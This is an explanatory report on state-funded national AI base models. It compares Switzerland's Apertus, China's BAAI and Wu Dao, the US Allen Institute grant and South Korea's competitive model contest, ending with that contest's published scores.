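# National programmes that train very large AI models for shared use

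## What a national base model is

A national base model is a large, general-purpose AI model that a state helps fund and that the country's universities, companies and public bodies may build on. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, made an early case for one in 2021 and 2022, when private companies trained most of the large models in the West. Switzerland, South Korea and the United States have since supported models with public money or public computers, each organising the work differently.

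### Making and adapting a base model

A base model is a large model that developers train on broad data and other people adapt to their own tasks. It is better known as a "foundation model". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common basis for others. Chinese researchers usually write "big model", which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues treat as equivalent to "foundation model" in *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), the Beijing academy's position paper.

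To build a national base model, developers first gather text from web pages, books and program code, remove junk and duplicates, and split the rest into tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the model learns by predicting each token from the text before it. The developers then train the model in a single long run on thousands of GPUs connected to work as one machine. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, the run searches for weights that minimise the average of −log p(next token | text so far) over the dataset. The run takes weeks or months and produces the final weights. Anyone who has these weights and suitable chips can run the model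 and change it.

The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss public model, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text using up to 4,096 GPUs (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the run took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At two bytes per weight, the finished file is about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

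A model fresh from this run continues text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant, and it has not been trained on any particular hospital's records. Others can adapt it in several ways. The cheapest is to describe the task in words, perhaps with an example or two, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a small dataset, say a few thousand court rulings with their summaries. Continued pretraining is further training on a large new body of data, such as text in a language that the original developers neglected. Whoever builds the finished product then adds filters, rules and search tools around the model. All of this costs much less than the first run because it starts from the weights that run produced.

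Sharing makes economic sense because the expensive step, training, needs to happen only once, and copying the resulting model costs almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues compare the arrangement to an electricity supply, with big models producing "intelligence" and everyone else drawing on them. A small business with few AI specialists would call the shared model through an interface instead of training its own. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by considering the needs of universities. Most AI researchers could no longer afford to train such models, and smaller ones were not always a fair substitute, since some abilities had appeared only in models above a certain size. They suggested public infrastructure like the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. They also considered pooling volunteers' home computers, but slow connections between the machines made that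 an unsolved technical problem.

Both papers also warn that any defect in the shared model passes into everything built on it. Sharing a model spreads the cost of training it, but someone still has to pay to run it. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so once people had put some 45 trillion tokens through Apertus, running it would have taken as much arithmetic as training it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls weights by themselves "inert" for this reason. Most users need an inference service, which runs the model on hosted chips and lets them send requests to it.

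### Open weights and full openness

How much others can do with a base model depends on what its developers release. Some keep the weights private and offer only an inference service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data may stay secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most models described as open are only open-weight. They name the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, among the few exceptions.

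A hospital that has only a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, keep patient data on site and fine-tune the model as it likes. But it cannot find out whether the model was trained on the questions in a medical test, or remove a dubious source from the training data and retrain. Tan and colleagues compare this with ordinary software, where access to the source code means access to the whole blueprint. Open weights provide "only the finished artifact", so outside researchers can observe what the model does but cannot check how it came to do it.

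Tan and colleagues note that the licence for LLaMA, the model family of the American company Meta, contains restrictions and lets Meta revoke it. In practice, nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But a company can keep the next version to itself, leaving a country that has built its public services on the old one with a model that gradually becomes outdated.

A developer that intends to publish everything, including its training data, has to leave out some useful text, because the copyright in such text is often unclear and sharing it is risky.

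### What makes a base model national

In this report, a base model is national if it is for shared use in a country and a state supports its training with money or time on state computers. Its weights do not have to be open, since a ministry could keep them private and still offer the model to every school and firm as a service. The model also does not have to be the best available.

A national base model is a narrower idea than "sovereign AI", the phrase most governments now prefer. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, defines sovereignty in technology broadly, as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) divides it into data, computing infrastructure, models and norms, and builds an index that is a weighted sum of a country's capacity in each, so a country can score respectably with hardly any spending on models.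 In the paper's equations, control over models also rises with the product of data capacity and computing capacity, so a state that is weak in either gains little from being strong in the other. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a country can develop models on top of foreign open weights but must build data centres to have domestic computing.

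Some governments have doubted that they need home-grown models. In November 2023, a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether the government planned a national research institute for foundation models. Puthucheary (2023), in *Developing Indigenous Capabilities for AI Foundation Models*, answered for the government that relying solely on indigenous capabilities is not usually necessary or beneficial. He pointed to Singapore's aviation industry, which thrives without owning aircraft technology. That comparison works as long as foreign suppliers keep selling. Puthucheary also promised continued support for research on foundation models.

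A national base model is distinct from the machines that could train one. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* describes an AI Research Resource whose first phase consists of two new supercomputers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that the American National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC likewise pool publicly funded computing for broad access. Such a centre grants GPU-hours (one chip for one hour each) to many projects, most of which need not involve a base model. A national model may come out of such a centre, but only if someone assembles the data and the people and uses a large share of the hours for one training run.

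A government contract with an AI company differs from a national base model because the state is a customer, and the company normally keeps ownership of what it sells. In December 2026, for example, two firms won the first contracts under a £180 million British procurement scheme that lets companies keep their intellectual property (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). The scheme covers AI technology in general, not just base models. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) presents it as backing for British AI companies. That backing is ordinary industrial policy, and it does not give universities a model to build on.

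The hardest cases are private products labelled "sovereign". Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the London company Cosine plans a model called Lumen Sovereign and has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others. Cosine is to train it on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. According to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*, the project is also backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, and its intended users are ministries, defence bodies, banks, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure that handle very sensitive data. Lumen Sovereign therefore meets the first condition. It does not currently meet the second, because Cosine is selling a secure product to particular customers. It would count as a national base model if Cosine let British universities and rival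 firms build on the weights, or on a service open to all.

### Four ways to organise the work

A state can give the whole job to a single state-linked institute, meaning a research body that a government founds, funds or steers, whatever its legal form. The standard example is the Beijing academy, which brought researchers from universities and companies into one programme and released very large models under its own name.

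In Switzerland, researchers at two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, led the work on Apertus, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supplied the machine and the engineers who keep it running. This division of work suits a country where the people who know how to train models and the people who own the chips work in different public bodies.

South Korea turned to companies and made them compete. Its state-run contest began in June 2025 with five teams and aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of leading frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given date (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). A contest gives the state access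 to industrial talent that it could not easily hire, but the winning companies also have their own businesses to run.

The United States has funded a non-profit. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, the federal agency for basic research, gave the Allen Institute a grant to build open models for science. The institute had already trained base models for years. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues named it as a notable exception in a field made up almost entirely of companies.

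### The contrast with private labs

A private lab is a company that trains large models with investors' money and sells access to them. When the Beijing academy's paper appeared, Clark, a co-founder of the American lab Anthropic, contrasted China with the West in *Import AI 290*. In Clark's view, well-resourced, government-linked researchers in China were setting out to build very big models, while in the West the private sector built them and academics mostly criticised them.

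That division no longer holds, if it ever fully did. China's strongest models now come from companies, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models, while Western states pay for public ones. Besides the Swiss and American programmes, Tan and colleagues describe OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions that trains fully open models on public supercomputers. It is more useful to compare companies with public programmes, since China and the West have both.

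Investors in a private lab expect a return from sales, so the lab favours customers who can pay. Bommasani and colleagues compare the result to the drug industry's neglect of malaria. Public money can support models that the market would not. According to Tan and colleagues, Sweden's GPT-SW3 began as a response to the poor performance of commercial models in Scandinavian languages. Governments often provide computing time instead of money. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) cites the French government's donation of computing to BigScience, an international collaboration, and the Swiss centre's part in Apertus. South Korea combines private and public funding. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that the companies competing in its programme train their models on government GPUs.

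Access to the weights separates national models from private ones less clearly. Many private labs keep their weights to themselves, but some companies give them away, and those free weights are among the most widely used in the world. National programmes exist to share their models, but their founders may mean different things by sharing. Yuan and colleagues wrote of small firms calling an interface, which doesn't require releasing the weights. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* that SK Telecom has promised results the Korean AI ecosystem can use jointly, which could mean anything from downloadable weights to discounted access. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* recommends that governments insist on "public money, public AI", with permissive licences as a condition of funding.

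The sharpest difference is in what developers publish. The Apertus team released its training code, data preparation scripts, evaluation tools and intermediate versions of the model along with the weights. Tan and colleagues find that academic and non-profit developers generally keep to this standard, while companies that release powerful open-weight models mostly say little about their training data. Companies have good reasons to withhold this information, including competition and the risk of copyright suits. Openness is tied more closely to the type of developer than to the source of the money, and a company that wins a state contest still has the same reasons to withhold information.

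In a private lab, management decides whether to release a model and can reverse that decision. Tan and colleagues mention reports that Meta will end open releases of LLaMA, and note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen coding tool in April 2026. In a public programme, the decision may lie with an institute's directors, a university consortium or a ministry, depending on how it is organised. Clark expected the Beijing academy's ties to government and universities to spread its models more evenly through China's AI sector than a gatekeeping company would, but made this forecast from the academy's position before anyone could check it. Public bodies also change their minds. Nam reports that in September 2026 the Korean government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation of its own contest, although the science minister insisted that the project would go on.

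## China's state-backed institutes and their plan for a shared model

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose models Clark expected to spread evenly through China's AI sector, opened in November 2018 with China's science minister and the mayor of Beijing in attendance. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science commission launched it jointly with Haidian, the district that contains Tsinghua and Peking universities. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) groups it with two slightly older Beijing institutes, for brain research and quantum information, that the city and the district also direct and support. Chinese officials call these "new research and development institutions". They are separate from ministries and universities, and their job is to do difficult research and pass the results to industry.

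### Who belongs to BAAI and who pays for it

BAAI describes itself as a non-profit whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 large Chinese models, lists BAAI's sponsors as the science ministry, the Beijing government and the city's Communist Party committee. Its scholars come from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leading figures from Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance also take part. Three years after its founding, BAAI had a research team of more than 260, but 94 of them were part-time "BAAI scholars".

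How much the state pays is hard to determine. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) put the stipends at more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) a year for each of 100 scientists, until 2021. Stipends alone therefore come to at least 50 million yuan a year. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission, whose duties include setting up and managing such institutes, spent about 10.1 billion yuan from the general budget in 2025, more than half of it on basic research, according to its *2025年度部门决算（公开）*. The accounts give no separate figure for BAAI, which is not among the commission's 19 subordinate units.

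In 2019, a writer for the newsletter ChinAI doubted that BAAI was adding much. The writer noted that BAAI's head had claimed a large image dataset as the institute's own work, although the paper on the dataset came from the company Megvii and credited BAAI as one of three funders. The writer also asked why Megvii and the retailer JD would set up joint laboratories with BAAI when they could work directly with a university.

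Huang Tiejun, BAAI's first dean and now its chairman, has since answered this in an interview published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Huang argues that a professor can work on theory alone, but building a complete system takes a team and money, and by the time a university has found them the field may have moved on. Companies have both but prefer methods that others have shown to work. BAAI has stable funding and a standing team, so it can take the risk. This is a reasonable case for having a state-linked institute do something first, but supplying it to a whole country for years afterwards is a different task.

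### The power plant

At BAAI's June 2021 conference, then-chairman Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, compared a large model to a power plant. In his analogy, the model turns data, its fuel, into intelligence, which reaches every application over a network as electricity does. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reports that Zhang called such models strategic infrastructure for AI.

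Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison the following spring in *A Roadmap for Big Model* and added an economic argument. Under the older method, an insurer that wanted software to sort claims had to collect thousands of labelled examples and hire specialists to tune a model by hand, and the resulting model was useful only for claims. Yuan and colleagues call this pattern "self-training self-use" and say it holds back the whole field. With a shared model, the insurer would need only a few examples or none. In their conclusion, they predict that most companies will build AI applications this way without spending anything on AI research, and that big models will replace operating systems.

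This forecast of how businesses would use AI was right. But it supports having few producers and many users, whether the producer is a Chinese institute or a private American company. The reason for wanting a Chinese producer was that foreign companies could restrict access to their models. OpenAI did not offer its GPT-3 interface in China, and Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models became a strategic resource. The expert also thought BAAI had a duty to release its own models.

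Comparing large models to utilities also leaves open who should own them. In an interview for *Large models to be key infrastructure in future* (Cheng, 2023), Huang still described large models as infrastructure like water and electricity. But he wanted the market to be the main driving force, with the government doing overall planning, and he did not expect anyone to hold a closed monopoly.

Yuan and colleagues devote a section of the Roadmap to governance. Their goals include fairness, robustness, accountability and explanations that let users challenge a decision, all of which would be familiar in a Western paper. A less familiar goal is "data autonomy", which means that the state should have the dominant say over data that bears on national security, the economy or people's livelihoods, partly by keeping such data inside the country. They want government, developers, users and outside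 organisations to govern big models together and to revise the rules as the technology changes. The government would lead, for example by making policy with technical help from research institutes.

The Roadmap's conclusion does not name a body to run the shared model or set a budget or timetable. The Roadmap also puts less emphasis on size than BAAI's publicity did. It says that larger models keep improving within a certain range, but that each increase in size brings a smaller gain and the upper limit is unknown. The Roadmap is therefore a plan only in a loose sense. It is mainly a survey of the field, about 200 pages long, with an opening and a conclusion that explain why shared models would be good for China.

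In April 2022, weeks after the survey's release, readers found plagiarism in more than ten sections, and BAAI admitted wrongdoing and referred the matter to outside experts. According to Ding and Xiao, journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students and given them as little as a week for an entire section. The plagiarism does not invalidate the survey's economic argument, but it casts doubt on BAAI's ability to coordinate nearly a hundred authors from 19 institutions, a lesson Ding and Xiao also draw. A shared model needs the same kind of coordination.

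Clark wrote about the Roadmap before the scandal and found its contents unremarkable and close to those of Stanford's paper on foundation models. Clark was more interested in who had signed it. Many of the authors had already built large models, which Stanford lacked the engineers to do, so Clark read the paper as the kind of statement of intent one would expect from Microsoft or Google. That record is much stronger evidence for Clark's reading than the asterisks beside the names of authors at New York University, Microsoft and other Western institutions, which Clark mistakenly took to mean that they had done the work at BAAI. The asterisks mark equal contribution, and the note "Produced by Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence" belongs to the paper's title.

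### Wu Dao and the 1.75 trillion parameters

That record consisted mostly of Wu Dao, a project BAAI had unveiled in March 2021. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's vice president for academic affairs, led its team of more than 100 scientists from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere.

Synced's *China's GPT-3?* explains that version 1.0 was four separate models. Wen Yuan was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, or weights. Wen Lan, with 1 billion, learned from 50 million pairs to match pictures to text. Wen Hui, with 11.3 billion, wrote poems and answered questions, and Wen Su worked on proteins and genes. BAAI planned an interface for companies and individuals, and was already discussing applications with Alibaba, the news agency Xinhua, a young company called Zhipu and others.

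None of these took much computing. According to Ding and Xiao, training Wen Yuan took 64 Nvidia V100 chips two weeks, or 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations. They give GPT-3's training compute as 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly 500 times as many as Wen Yuan.

Three months later BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. It was ten times the size of GPT-3 and slightly larger than the previous record holder, Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion. English-language reports described it as the largest language model ever trained, a single system that could do everything from writing to protein folding.

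Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was again a set of models, rather than a single system with 1.75 trillion parameters. The set included new versions of the language model Wen Yuan and of Wen Lan, an image generator called CogView, and M6, which Alibaba had built with Tsinghua. The largest of these in their table is a version of Wen Yuan with 198 billion parameters. They could find no paper that clearly describes a model with 1.75 trillion, so outsiders had no way to assess it. BAAI nonetheless continued to treat the number as the size of one model. In the Roadmap, Yuan and colleagues list "WuDao" as a single entry in a table of models, with 1.75 trillion parameters.

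Another reason parameter counts from this period are misleading is that many of the biggest models were mixtures of experts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. Most of its weights are therefore unused for any given token, so a model with a trillion weights may do no more arithmetic, and perform no better, than an ordinary (dense) model a fraction of its size.

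Ding and Xiao's table shows that a model with more parameters can take less computing to train. Alibaba's M6-10T, a mixture of experts, had 10 trillion parameters and took 5.5 × 10²¹ operations to train. PanGu-α, a dense model from Huawei and several partners, had 207 billion parameters and took 5.8 × 10²² operations, so M6-10T used about a tenth of the computing despite having 48 times the parameters.

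A dense model with Wu Dao 2.0's headline figure of 1.75 trillion parameters, trained on as much text as GPT-3, would have needed ten times GPT-3's compute. The highest figure Ding and Xiao record for any part of Wu Dao 2.0 is 2.7 × 10²² floating-point operations for CogView, about a twelfth of GPT-3's total, though they have no figure for M6 or the new Wen Yuan. Whatever the headline figure counted, it was a poor guide to how capable the models were.

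The individual models and tools were better than the way they were presented. CogView's developers reported that it beat OpenAI's image generator DALL-E on a standard test, and Wen Hui outperformed well-known Western models such as BERT and T5 on a range of language tasks. BAAI also released a dataset with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English, and a tool called FastMoE that let developers turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts with one line of code. Researchers still cite FastMoE, for instance in *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), a paper on training such models on more than 10,000 GPUs.

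### Chips and three other state laboratories

Most of the Chinese models of 2020 to 2022 ran on American hardware. Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the most popular chips in Ding and Xiao's sample, and the developers of only 3 of the 26 models explicitly said they had trained without Nvidia. Computing power was also scarce. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG language model for 120 days on 128 A100s but stopped after 35 days. A few developers did match GPT-3. Inspur, a state-owned server maker, trained its Yuan 1.0 with 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, the most in the sample and more than any model from BAAI, which had attracted much attention.

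Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up in 2018, mattered mainly because it had Chinese chips. It has its own cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, called Cloud Brain. The lab, Huawei, Peking University and the start-up Recurrent AI together trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend 910s. The project showed that Chinese hardware could train a dense model larger than GPT-3, but the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, roughly one for every five weights.

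A year later that looked like a serious shortfall. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. As Clark explained in the newsletter issue that covered the Roadmap, Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per weight. It beat a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computing. Ding and Xiao think this result weakened the push for ever larger models.

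Peng Cheng later lent its Ascend chips to Baidu for the ERNIE 3.0 Titan model, and it has since made its own open-source language model, PengCheng Mind. Its larger project is the China Computing Net, which it leads with Huawei. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes this as a grid that links AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers and combines different kinds of chips. Gao Wen, the lab's director, also compares it to electricity, saying that users will pay for computing power and receive it online without caring where it comes from.

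Gao's grid and Zhang Hongjiang's power plant are similar analogies for nearly opposite policies. Zhang wanted to share the finished model so that others would not have to train one, while Gao wants to share the chips, which makes it easier for everyone to train their own.

The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017. The lab took part in BaGuaLu, the most extreme example of a large parameter count. In 2022 researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab ran a mixture-of-experts model on the new Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi, a Chinese machine whose processors were made with a fairly old 14-nanometre process. According to a table by Ding and Xiao, the model had 14.5 trillion parameters, and the system could train one with up to 174 trillion. Reports often give the larger figure as the model's size, as Ding and Xiao do at one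 point. The team presented the work at a conference on parallel programming. The project is best understood as a test of whether a Chinese-made supercomputer could handle this kind of training, and it did not provide a model that firms could use through an interface.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to what BAAI set out to do. It develops a family of general-purpose models called Intern. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian identifies it as one of the few state bodies that build such models, since most of the others make specialised ones, such as Tongji University's "CivilGPT" for civil engineering. In July 2023 the government also chose the lab to lead Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other companies in drafting national standards for large language models, but it did not ask the companies to share a model.

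By then the government had changed how it funded this research. Ding and Xiao point out that it used to finance science mainly through a national foundation's grants to individual projects. With BAAI, Peng Cheng and Zhejiang, it turned to what Ding and Xiao call "big science", in which a few laboratories pool money, people and machines from government, universities and industry. That approach suits work as expensive as training large models, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them.

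### How the models actually spread

Clark's forecast depended on the researchers behind the Roadmap going on to build large models. For a short while the evidence supported it. When Ding and Xiao tried to get access to Chinese large models in January 2023, they found only four that were open to the public. Two of those were the Wu Dao platform, from the state-linked institute BAAI, and GLM-130B, a language model that BAAI had built with Tsinghua and Zhipu. Wu Dao had a user agreement and GLM-130B had an application form, but neither was restricted to members.

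The plan for a shared model did not last. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Chinese companies and laboratories rushed to build their own models. By May 2023 there were at least 79, and many more followed. According to MERICS, developers often built these on Meta's LLaMA. This is probably the strongest evidence against the plan, because it shows that when Chinese firms wanted a common base, many chose a foreign company's model over the one their own government had helped to pay for.

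Later evidence comes from China's registry of AI models, which developers must file with regulators before offering them to the public. Qian reviewed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found that private companies have led both model development and deployment since 2023. State bodies have become more active but remain secondary. Filings rose a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which fits reports that firms were hurrying to deploy it or compete with it.

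The registry lists all versions of a model as one entry and omits internal and military systems. Some cities also pay companies for each filing, which inflates the numbers. Despite these limitations, a widely used public model from BAAI would appear in the registry.

Clark was therefore right that Chinese developers would not depend on a gatekeeper, but wrong about the reason. The models spread because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights for free. They spread fairly unevenly, with five provinces accounting for more than 80 percent of the models that organisations have developed or deployed.

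### From Wu Dao to Zhipu

Clark's condition was met when many of the people behind Wu Dao went on to build large models, though they did so at companies. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*, reports that some of Wu Dao's researchers were by then leading prominent AI start-ups.

Zhipu is the easiest case to trace. Wen Hui, the 11.3-billion-parameter model in Wu Dao 1.0, introduced a training method called GLM. Its developers blanked out stretches of text and had the model fill them in word by word, so that one model learned both to understand and to write text. BAAI and Tsinghua were among the institutions behind Wen Hui in March 2021, when BAAI was only talking to Zhipu about applications. In August 2022 Zhipu joined BAAI and Tsinghua as a developer of GLM-130B, which used the same approach at more than ten times the size. Zhipu,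 which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, has kept the GLM name for its models and has sold shares to the public in Hong Kong.

BAAI's share of the credit is hard to determine. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, where Tang Jie's group would have worked on language models even without BAAI. BAAI added computing time, a hundred collaborators and publicity when few investors in China were interested in large models. That may have brought Zhipu forward by a year or two, but there is no way to test this.

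Location is even weaker evidence. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026) counts 19 of China's 50 most valuable AI companies in Beijing, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Of those 19, 16 are in Haidian, the district that helped launch BAAI. But Haidian has had China's best universities and many of its technology firms for decades, so it would probably lead such a list anyway.

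DeepSeek, whose models did more than any others to give China a common base, grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba contributed M6 to Wu Dao 2.0, but it had its own researchers and cloud. *Built and Owned* (2026), a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese business, describes the country's AI boom as controlled by founders and financed by big technology companies. These firms do receive state subsidies and vouchers for computing time, but they decide what to train and what to give away.

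### What BAAI does now

BAAI has moved to work that companies neglect, including software for Chinese chips. Every AI model relies on small routines, such as the one that multiplies two tables of numbers, and programmers have to write these for a particular kind of chip. They write most of them for Nvidia's chips first. A laboratory that buys processors from Huawei has to adapt the routines, and adapt them again if the next batch comes from a different supplier.

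FlagOS, an open-source project that BAAI leads, collects such routines in a common form and translates them for many brands of chip, so that developers can move a model between them with little rewriting. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) records the announcement of version 2.0 in March 2026. BAAI itself needs such software because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. FlagOS is also a good candidate for public money, because each chipmaker would like software that works best on its own products, and a neutral layer is most useful to everybody else.

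The other part is research on models that handle more than text. Most image and video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. BAAI's Emu3 works like a language model instead. Its developers convert pictures and video into tokens, mix them with text, and train a single model to predict the next token, whether it represents text, an image or video. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, and according to Huang, Emu3 performs about as well as leading specialised models at describing and generating images. The researchers also trained a version that outputs robot movements. Huang reports that it matched purpose-built systems on CALVIN, which tests whether a robot can carry out several instructions in a row.

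A larger successor, Emu3.5, followed in 2025. Huang thinks it is beginning to predict how physical scenes change, which is what researchers want from a "world model". He is not a neutral judge, since he believes next-token prediction is the only way to reach general intelligence. Emu3 is the kind of risky project that he says companies avoid, and he expects them to invest much larger sums once BAAI has shown that it works.

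BAAI has also started making finished products. At its June 2026 conference, it presented four AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026) describes several of them. One, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, reads heart scans. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, says it diagnoses as accurately as the hospital's top heart specialists and could bring their skill to small local hospitals. Another helps scientists search the literature, design experiments and write. A third is a personal assistant, which conference visitors could use to talk to digital doubles of BAAI's experts.

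These may well be useful, but they reverse the 2021 plan, under which BAAI was supposed to provide large models for others to build applications on. Companies now provide most of the large models, and BAAI is building applications.

### Whether the plan failed

If the plan was for a state-linked institute to train the model on which China's firms build, it failed quickly. For about two years, BAAI offered one of the few large models that Chinese developers could use, but it lost that position as soon as companies saw that there was money in the technology. It probably could not have kept up, because that meant training a new and more expensive model every few months, with staff whom start-ups could pay far more.

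Huang would say that the plan was always for an institute to take the early risk and for companies to take over. That describes Zhipu's history fairly well, and Wu Dao looks like a cheap way to produce skilled people and working methods. But this differs from the idea Zhang Hongjiang presented in 2021, because a laboratory that hands its discoveries to industry does not give a country a shared model under public control. Small Chinese firms did get cheap access to powerful models, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped, but the companies that provide it are free to stop.

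In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who sits on China's main political advisory body, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had scattered the country's computing power and was delaying "sovereign-level foundation models". He wanted the state to pool its resources as it once did to build nuclear bombs and a satellite. DeepSeek released R1 within a year without such a campaign.

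## How governments choose who trains the model

South Korea first did the opposite of what Zhang Yunquan recommended for China. Its science ministry divided publicly funded chips among several companies, made them compete, and planned to drop one about every six months. By the autumn of 2026 the ministry had decided that this would not produce one of the world's best models, so it announced a second programme that concentrates money and chips. It intends to run both. Outsiders can follow the Korean case in unusual detail because the ministry has published the contest's scores and had to defend its decisions in parliament.

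### Five teams and the first elimination

The contest's 95 percent target was awkward because it rises whenever a leading lab releases a better model. Fifteen consortia applied after the launch in June 2025, and the ministry chose five in August. Their leaders were LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of Korea's largest search company) and NC AI (part of a games company). The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory, was one of many partners in NC AI's consortium. Companies led the Korean effort with help from state researchers, the reverse of the arrangement in Wu Dao, which BAAI led.

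The ministry supported the teams mainly with computing time. Two of the teams, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, received none at first because they were renting chips to the government for the other teams to use. In the first half of 2026 each team had around 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, and Lee reports that the ministry raised this to about 1,000 for the second half. The number of teams fell from four to three between those periods, so the ministry could give each remaining team more chips while the total stayed at roughly 3,000.

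The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of the planned one. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for using part of a Chinese model, which broke the rule that teams must train from scratch. NC AI's team, which included ETRI, was eliminated because of its score. That left three teams, so the ministry reopened applications for a fourth. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to reapply. The place went to Motif Technologies, a startup that had applied unsuccessfully the year before.

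### How Motif lost

On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif was eliminated after six months and that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would go on to the third round, although Motif's model, Motif 3, had done best on the benchmarks. The ministry itself pointed out that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on one international index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China.

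The evaluation was worth 100 points. Benchmarks counted for 40, divided between that international index and tests by a Korean government agency. A panel of experts gave up to 35. Users gave the remaining 25, of which 15 came from people who work with AI and 10 from members of the public. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, list the results:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
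|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The user scores decided which team was eliminated, even though they counted for only 25 of the 100 points. They varied by 5.0 points between teams. The expert scores, worth up to 35 points, varied by only 2.4 and so hardly separated the teams. Without the user scores, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points out of 75, and LG would have been eliminated with 50.1.

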